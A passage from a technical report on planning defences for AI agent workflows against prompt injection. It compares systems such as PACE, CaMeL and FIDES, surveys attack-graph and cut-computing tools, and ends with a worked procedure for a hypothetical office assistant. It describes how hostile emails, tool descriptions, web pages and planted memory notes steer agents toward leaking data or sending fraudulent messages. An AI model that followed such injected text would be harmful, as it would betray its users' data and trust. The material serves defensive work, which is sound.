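| Authority check and adaptation | 0% / 66.2% | 0% / 31.7% | 0% / 100% |
| All three | 0% / 67.2% | 0% / 33.3% | 0% / 100% |

Adaptation means changes to how PACE handles a call at the moment of execution, intended to avoid unnecessary refusals.

Path cutting alone made the agent nearly useless, probably because the graph treats outside text and protected data as separate dangers, and either one triggers a cut. When an assistant answers an email, it takes the recipient's address from that email, so its reply has an argument from an untrusted source. The fault tree for the office assistant's customer records avoided this problem by requiring the attacker's text, the records and an exit together.

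The authority check stopped about as many attacks in these three tests and let the agent complete far more tasks, because it distinguishes replies the user asked for from those the user didn't. Adding path cutting to it changed almost nothing. The only sign of a benefit was on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, where a few attacks got past the other two parts but none got past all three together. That comparison has only 24 cases, and adaptation alone also stopped every attack there.

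The authority check has drawbacks of its own. On MCPTox, which hides attacks in tool descriptions, it raised the refusal rate from 42% to 99% when used alone, and adding adaptation brought it below 2%. Someone also has to describe each tool's effects and write the rules for turning requests into permissions, and PACE refuses any call it has no description for. The researchers did this work for each benchmark before the final tests. A company would have to do it for its own tools and repeat it whenever those tools change.

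The reported loss of task success also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. On the full benchmarks, the complete system lost at most 2.9 percentage points. On the 60 AgentDyn cases in the component test, task success fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. *PACE* notes that the smaller set has a different mix of tasks but doesn't explain why the losses differ so much.

#### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 also restrict where information can flow. CaMeL works out the agent's plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything from outside. Outside text can fill in values, but it can't add steps. In the attack graph, this removes the link from outside text to the choice of action. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and checks the labels as the agent plans its tool calls.

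The PACE researchers reran both on current models. Each cell again gives attack success and then task success, using the most successful type of attack on each benchmark:

| Model | Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 32.5% / 63.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | PACE | 0% / 59.7% | 0% / 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 100% / 73.8% | 19.5% / 74.8% |
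| GPT-5.6 Luna | CaMeL | 36.1% / 57.0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | PACE | 8.1% / 72.1% | 0% / 73.6% |

CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn, probably because it fixes the plan in advance. In many everyday tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent finds, as when a user says "do what the email from the landlord asks". Cutting the link between outside text and the agent's actions stops the attack but also keeps the agent from completing these tasks.

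These results come from a rival's tests. CaMeL's design should leave an attacker little influence over which actions an agent takes, but *PACE* doesn't explain why attacks still succeeded 36% of the time on AgentDojo. The researchers also had to adapt CaMeL to AgentDyn, which may have caused some of the lost tasks.

The results for FIDES vary even more. On WASP with Qwen, agents using FIDES completed none of the users' tasks, and one type of attack succeeded 40% of the time with FIDES and 14% without it. On PASB, agents using FIDES completed at least 98% of tasks with all three models. A company considering either design should test it on its own tasks before relying on these numbers.

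*SafeFlow* reports a smaller loss in average task completion, from 95.0% without a defence to 90.6% with it. It wrongly blocked 5.9% of harmless runs. A more detailed set of 14 labels lowered attack success from 12.7% to 8.9% but raised wrongful blocks to 7.4%. On harmful workflows, the checks added an average of 8.8 seconds and nearly four calls to a language model.

#### When the prices are wrong

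Airlock offers the most direct test of premise (c) because it compares the weight assigned to each cut with the work the cut actually destroyed. The software estimates a switch's weight mainly from the healthy tasks it would interrupt at that moment. The rank correlation between weight and lost work was only 0.13.

One reason is that shutting down a currently idle agent appears to disrupt almost nothing, even if the agent has a full afternoon of work ahead. This and similar errors in estimating disruption accounted for 51 of the 57 healthy tasks that the minimum cut lost. When the researchers weighted permissions by the work each agent could still be expected to do, the correlation rose to 0.7, though they checked this only on recorded runs.

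Inaccurate estimates of how much work each switch would interrupt did less harm than the correlation suggests. Most runs lost no healthy work, because holding back a single message or action was enough and the estimates for such narrow switches were correctly low. The estimates matter more when every available control interrupts a lot of work. Containment doesn't depend on them, because *Airlock* accepts only sets of switches that separate the fault from the protected actions.

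The definition of useful work can matter more than the estimates. In a smart-home test, an assistant answered questions using a device schedule that contained an error. The minimum cut removed its permission to control the lamp but still let it answer questions, because the researchers had not classed its replies as protected. When the alert came late, the assistant kept answering under the cut, but every answer relied on the bad schedule, whereas quarantine stopped it from answering. If useful work were measured by counting answers, the cut would appear to have preserved the service.

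The researchers then simulated the same service with an early alert and two ways of valuing answers based on the bad schedule. When those answers counted as worthless, the minimum cut stopped the assistant from reading the schedule, and the assistant answered every question correctly in all 120 pairs of runs. When they counted as useful work, the cut let the assistant read the schedule, and the simulations produced 13,556 wrong answers.

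## What the available tools can do

PACE and Airlock each build a graph and compute a cut, but both are research systems that intervene while agents are running. A team that wants to plan its controls in advance has to combine tools made for other purposes.

ATAG and MulVAL derive attack graphs from facts and rules. Fast-MCS and NetworkX compute cuts on any graph the user supplies. BloodHound maps which accounts can control which others, and now includes some AI agents. Agent Scan looks for dangerous combinations of agent tools. G-CTR uses a language model to draw an attack graph from security test logs.

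| Tool | Draws the agent graph itself? | AND conditions? | Computes a cut? | Probabilities? | Outside tests | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG | Partly, from a description of the application | Yes | No, ranks paths | Attack success rates | None known | Paper June 2026; database public, no numbered releases |
| MulVAL | No, needs facts and rules | Yes | No | Only in extensions | Yes, on ordinary networks | First published 2005 |
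| Fast-MCS | No | No | Yes, all minimal cuts | No | None known | February 2026 |
| NetworkX | No | No | Yes, one cheapest cut | No | In wide general use | Updated regularly |
| BloodHound | Yes, for some Microsoft agents | No | No, lists paths and choke points | No | None known for agents | 19 November 2026 |
| Agent Scan | Partly, finds installed tools | One fixed pattern | No | No | One small review | Version 0.5.17 or later |
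| G-CTR | From security-test logs | No | No, suggests where to inspect | Effort scores | None known | January 2026 |

None of these tools both draws an agent workflow and computes a cut for it, so a team needs to use at least two of them or do part of the work by hand. The table has the least information on outside tests, probably because nobody has settled how to run them. In June 2026 AMTSO, which sets standards for testing security software, had only a proposed draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026).

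### ATAG and MulVAL

ATAG is still hard to use outside a laboratory. In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues said its code was available, but the reference for the code read "Will-be-provided". In the version published in June 2026, they apply ATAG to a third application but still describe the method as a first step toward a toolset.

The vulnerability database is public, but it has hardly grown. In March 2026 its GitHub page, atag2025's *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, showed 14 commits, no releases and the same three source papers as at the start. Those papers date from 2023 and 2024, and two of them study jailbreaks rather than injection, so they give little idea of how often a 2026 model follows instructions in a hostile email. The licence also forbids commercial use, which may deter companies from building the data into a product.

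MulVAL is free and open-source, and researchers still extend it two decades after its first publication. Gandhi and colleagues chose it partly because a 2013 comparison of seven tools found it the easiest to extend and the most scalable, though they note that commercial tools may scale better and be easier to use. MulVAL has also had the most informative outside test of any tool in the table, but it performed poorly, as attackers took over 34 machines that it had ruled out.

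A team that only wants to check reachability can skip ATAG's rules. The two facts and one rule that described the office assistant will run in any Datalog engine.

### Programs that compute the cut

The easiest way to compute a minimum cut is with a general graph library. NetworkX, a free library for the Python programming language, needs one line per link:

```
import networkx as nx
G = nx.DiGraph()
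G.add_edge("attacker", "email")                  # no cost, so never cut
G.add_edge("attacker", "web")
G.add_edge("email", "reader", capacity=10)       # link 1
# links 2 to 8 go here in the same way
G.add_edge("researcher", "outside", capacity=1)  # link 9
cost, sides = nx.minimum_cut(G, "attacker", "outside")
```

With all nine links entered, this returns a cost of 5 and splits the nodes into two groups. The links to close are those from the attacker's group to the other group, here links 8 and 9. NetworkX treats a link with no capacity as impossible to cut. This helps when joining the two sources, but if someone forgets to enter a link's cost as its capacity, the cut will avoid that link regardless of its actual cost.

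NetworkX returns one cheapest cut, but a company may want alternatives because the people who run the workflow may refuse it. *Fast-MCS* (Janardhanan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that lists every minimal cut between two points. The program first lists the routes, then picks the element that appears on the most routes, splits the list into routes with and without that element, and repeats. It builds cuts from the resulting groups and discards any that contain a smaller cut.

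The makers tested it on 13 communication networks of 11 to 40 nodes. They report that it was about 100 times faster than trying every combination on the smaller networks and more than 1,000 times faster on larger ones. Compared with a better rival method, it was less than a tenth of a second slower on small networks and at least 80% faster on the largest. For an agent workflow with ten links, this speed hardly matters because trying every combination is already instant.

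Fast-MCS doesn't include costs or probabilities, so the user has to work out the cost of each cut afterwards. Janardhanan and colleagues say it can handle links, but they explain the method only for removing nodes. To save time, it drops any route that visits a node it could have reached directly from an earlier one. In the office assistant, it drops route 1-4-5-8 because the Reader can reach the Planner directly over link 3, and 2-7-8 because the Researcher has its own exit. This gives correct cuts for removing agents but can give wrong ones for closing links. Closing links 1 and 9 blocks every remaining route, for example, but an attack from a hostile web page can still get out through the Planner. A user can avoid the problem by adding a node in the middle of every link and deleting those nodes instead.

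### BloodHound and borrowed identities

BloodHound is the closest thing to an attack-graph product for agents. Its maker, SpecterOps, added AI agents to the paid edition, BloodHound Enterprise, in July 2026. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, observes that an agent often uses the permissions of someone other than the person using it. For example, an employee with few permissions may be allowed to use an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent may log in to other systems as the colleague who made it, and that colleague may have access to sensitive data. Each of these settings is reasonable, but together they give the employee a route to the data.

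If the agent is public, anyone with its URL has the same route. In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, a single "blueprint" can control several agents' identities, so an attacker who takes over a blueprint may get all the identities it controls. For a defender, a blueprint is like a credential shared by several links.

The software collects much of this graph itself. It covers Entra's agent identities, Copilot Studio, the automation tool Power Automate and part of the agent platform Azure AI Foundry. Shamir lists what it leaves out, including Foundry's agents, the connections within a Foundry project, and links between Foundry agents. The software omits any relationship it can't yet collect reliably.

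That policy reduces false alarms, which is sensible for a product that staff check every day. It is unsuitable for computing a cut, because including too many links is safer than including too few. A team that uses BloodHound's graph to compute a cut should add the missing relationships by hand.

BloodHound can accept nodes and arrows from other systems through its OpenGraph feature. According to SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview*, it finds paths in such data only if the user also supplies a schema, a file that defines the types of node and arrow. The schema must declare which types of arrow an attacker can follow. Without a schema, BloodHound treats all arrows as impassable. Both the free and paid editions can find paths, but only the paid one provides findings, advice on fixes and risk measures.

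The graph has a bigger gap for prompt injection because it tracks identities and permissions, not text. It could represent the Planner's right to read customer records (link 5), but it has no standard arrow for a stranger's email that becomes a task (link 3). A reasonable workaround is to treat an agent that reads outside email as one that anybody can use, and draw an arrow to it from an anonymous outsider. AIHound, a program that finds the credentials and configuration files of AI tools on a computer, has the same limit. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* explains how to load AIHound's results into the free edition of BloodHound.

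#### Choke points in the cloud

Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that the paid edition can also follow a path between cloud platforms and cut it at the most effective choke point. This is the maker's description, and blocking a choke point doesn't necessarily close every route. SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026) records that an October release added a ranking of findings by how many steps they are from the most critical accounts. Distance is only a rough guide to urgency, because a short path can be harder to use than a long one.

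SpecterOps updates the product often, most recently on 19 November according to its *Release notes* (2026). The frequent updates are an advantage over the research code because agent platforms change just as often.

Microsoft's security products also list attack paths through cloud resources. A company could instead draw the graph from its logs, but this is awkward for agents. According to Microsoft, its activity logs record an agent's requests as coming from an application or a user, so analysts have to match those logs with the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents.

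A related problem is that tools that scan program code can miss a language model's role in an attack route. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes how TITO, a program that reads a code repository and maps its data flows, originally reported a risky database query without recognising that a language model had chosen the query's contents. Developers may then put the fix in the wrong place, because the query is only the last step in the attack route.

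### Scanners for toxic flows

Invariant Labs (2025), now part of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool in the sequence may work as intended. The analysis applies the AND gate of the "lethal trifecta", which requires all three elements to be present, to the tools that someone has installed.

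The analysis is part of Snyk's free scanner, *Agent Scan*, which automatically finds the configuration files of popular agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Users need a Snyk account to run it, according to TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of Snyk's instructions. The scanner is probably the quickest useful check available for developers who have connected many tools to a coding agent and no longer remember them all.

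The scanner is less suited to a workflow like the office assistant, where hostile text reaches the Planner through other agents and through memory. A list of installed tools doesn't show those links. The scanner also reports dangerous combinations without working out the fewest tools a team could remove to break them all. A team can do that itself by treating each reported flow as an attack set and looking for the smallest group of tools that includes at least one from every set.

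Outsiders recommend toxic flow analysis, but none seems to have measured how many dangerous flows it misses. The consultancy Thoughtworks put it in the "Assess" category, for ideas worth exploring, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025). In a later edition of that entry, Thoughtworks strongly encourages teams to use it and reports that its staff have seen similar risks in add-on skills for agents. GearScope (2026), a small review site, tried the scanner in May and lists six warning codes for toxic flows. A proper test would be to plant known dangerous flows in a set of agents and count how many the scanner finds.

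### Graphs drawn by language models

Writing an attack graph by hand takes time, so several groups have tried using a language model instead. The best-measured attempt is G-CTR, a system that Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Cybersecurity AI*. A model reads the log of a security test run by an AI agent and lists the steps and the connections between them. Software then cleans up the graph, for example by joining separate starting points and ignoring routes that loop.

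Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared five models with human experts on five tests of real websites. They report that the models found 70% to 90% of the experts' key nodes. The models took less than a minute per graph and cost between 5 and 64 cents, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes.

The range can't hold for every graph if it counts all nodes. On one website, the expert's graph had nine nodes, while GPT-4o's had four, Grok 4's five and o3's six, so those three could have matched at most 44% to 67% of the expert's nodes. GPT-4o also missed the central flaw on another site, o3 skipped a step on one path, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked parts of the final report as vulnerabilities. Current models are well ahead of these and would probably do better.

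The more important limit for cuts is that the 70% to 90% figure measures nodes, while a cut depends on links. If a model left the memory out of the office assistant's graph, three links would disappear with it. The set {3, 7, 9} would then look like a cut, although a planted note could still reach the Planner. G-CTR also caps a graph at 25 nodes to discourage invented ones, which makes omissions more likely in a large workflow. It works from security-test logs, so its accuracy may be quite different on an agent workflow's code or settings.

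G-CTR calculates how a defender with limited time should divide inspections among the nodes, much as the reviewer at the office assistant's exits did, so its output isn't a cut either. In one example it assigns 67% of the effort to one node and 33% to another, and gives the attacker a 3.5% chance of success. The 3.5% comes from scores for the messages, text and money the testing agent used between steps, so it isn't a measured success rate.

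The same model produces a different graph each time it is run on the same log. A team can make some use of this variation when finding a cut by running the model several times on its code and settings, keeping every link that appears in any run, and having a developer check each one. A wrong link adds a few minutes of checking. The model should only add links to a graph that someone has drawn from the code, never remove them.

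### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS supply

Threat-modelling standards help with a different task, remembering which kinds of attack to look for. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a Top 10 for agent applications in December 2025. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods attackers use against AI systems.

The OWASP categories and ATLAS both work well as checklists. For each link in the graph, a team can check which of the listed attacks could use it. Other tools already use the lists this way. *AASTF* sorts more than 130 ready-made attacks on agents by OWASP category. Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) matches its own attack scenarios to ATLAS and finds the most public reports in two areas, the misuse of agents' tools and attacks through the software supply chain. This is a reason to check links exposed to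 these attacks first, although public reports partly reflect what researchers choose to study.

The lists don't show how likely an attack is to cross each link. Gandhi and colleagues point out that ATLAS gives neither the model versions an attack works on nor the exact procedure, and an injection's success depends heavily on both. OWASP's scoring system for agent risks can help sort concerns, but a severity score doesn't measure the chance that an attack crosses a link.

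Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, publishes the *LLM Security Database*, which summarises published attacks and names the models each was tested on, including versions as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many companies now run newer models than these. Developers' system cards are usually more current, but the attack success rates in them also go out of date when attackers improve. A team without good numbers can still compute the minimal cut set and use rough guesses to decide which link to close first.

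### A procedure for about ten links

For a workflow as small as the office assistant, a team can do everything on paper, probably in an afternoon:

1. Draw an arrow for every channel that can carry text or data, including memory, shared folders and permissions that nobody uses. Check the drawing against the code and a few weeks of logs.
2. Write down each harm separately, with everything that has to come together for it to happen.
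3. Work backwards from each harm and list the minimal attack sets, assuming that every model obeys whatever it reads.
4. Make a table with a row for each attack set and a column for each link, and mark the links each set needs.
5. Look for a column with a mark in every row. Closing that link is enough. Then look for pairs of columns that cover every row between them, then groups of three, skipping any group that contains a smaller solution.
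6. Cross out solutions that rely on a filter to close a link. Price the rest, and ask the people who would lose something whether they can accept it.
7. Among solutions with similar prices, choose one that closes every source, every way out of the protected data or every exit, because an undrawn link inside the workflow can't defeat it.
8. Test each control by issuing the harmful call directly, as if the model had already been fooled. Repeat the procedure whenever someone adds a tool or a permission.

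Steps 4 and 5 are the slow method that Janardhanan and colleagues used as a baseline for Fast-MCS. With ten links, there are only 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to check, and most take only a glance to rule out.

Suppose the harm is a fraudulent message that the office assistant sends in the company's name. For this to happen, the attacker's text has to reach the Planner, and link 8 has to be open. The workflow now includes link 10, from the Planner to the Researcher.

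| Attack set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 8} | x | | x | | | | | x | | |
| {2, 7, 8} | | x | | | | | x | x | | |
| {1, 4, 5, 8} | x | | | x | x | | | x | | |
| {1, 4, 6, 7, 8} | x | | | x | | x | x | x | | |

The column for link 8 is full, so closing that link alone prevents the fraud at a cost of 4. If staff refuse to write and send every message themselves, as closing link 8 requires, the lowest-cost alternatives, such as closing links 1 and 7, have a cost of 13. At that cost, the company would do better to look for a narrower control on link 8, such as software that lets the Planner send only fixed templates to existing customers.

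The team should put the attack sets for all its harms into one table before choosing which links to close. The lowest-cost way to protect the customer records was to close links 5 and 6, at a cost of 3. Also closing link 8 to stop the fraud brings the total cost to 7. Closing only links 8 and 9 prevents both harms at a cost of 5, even with link 10 in place.
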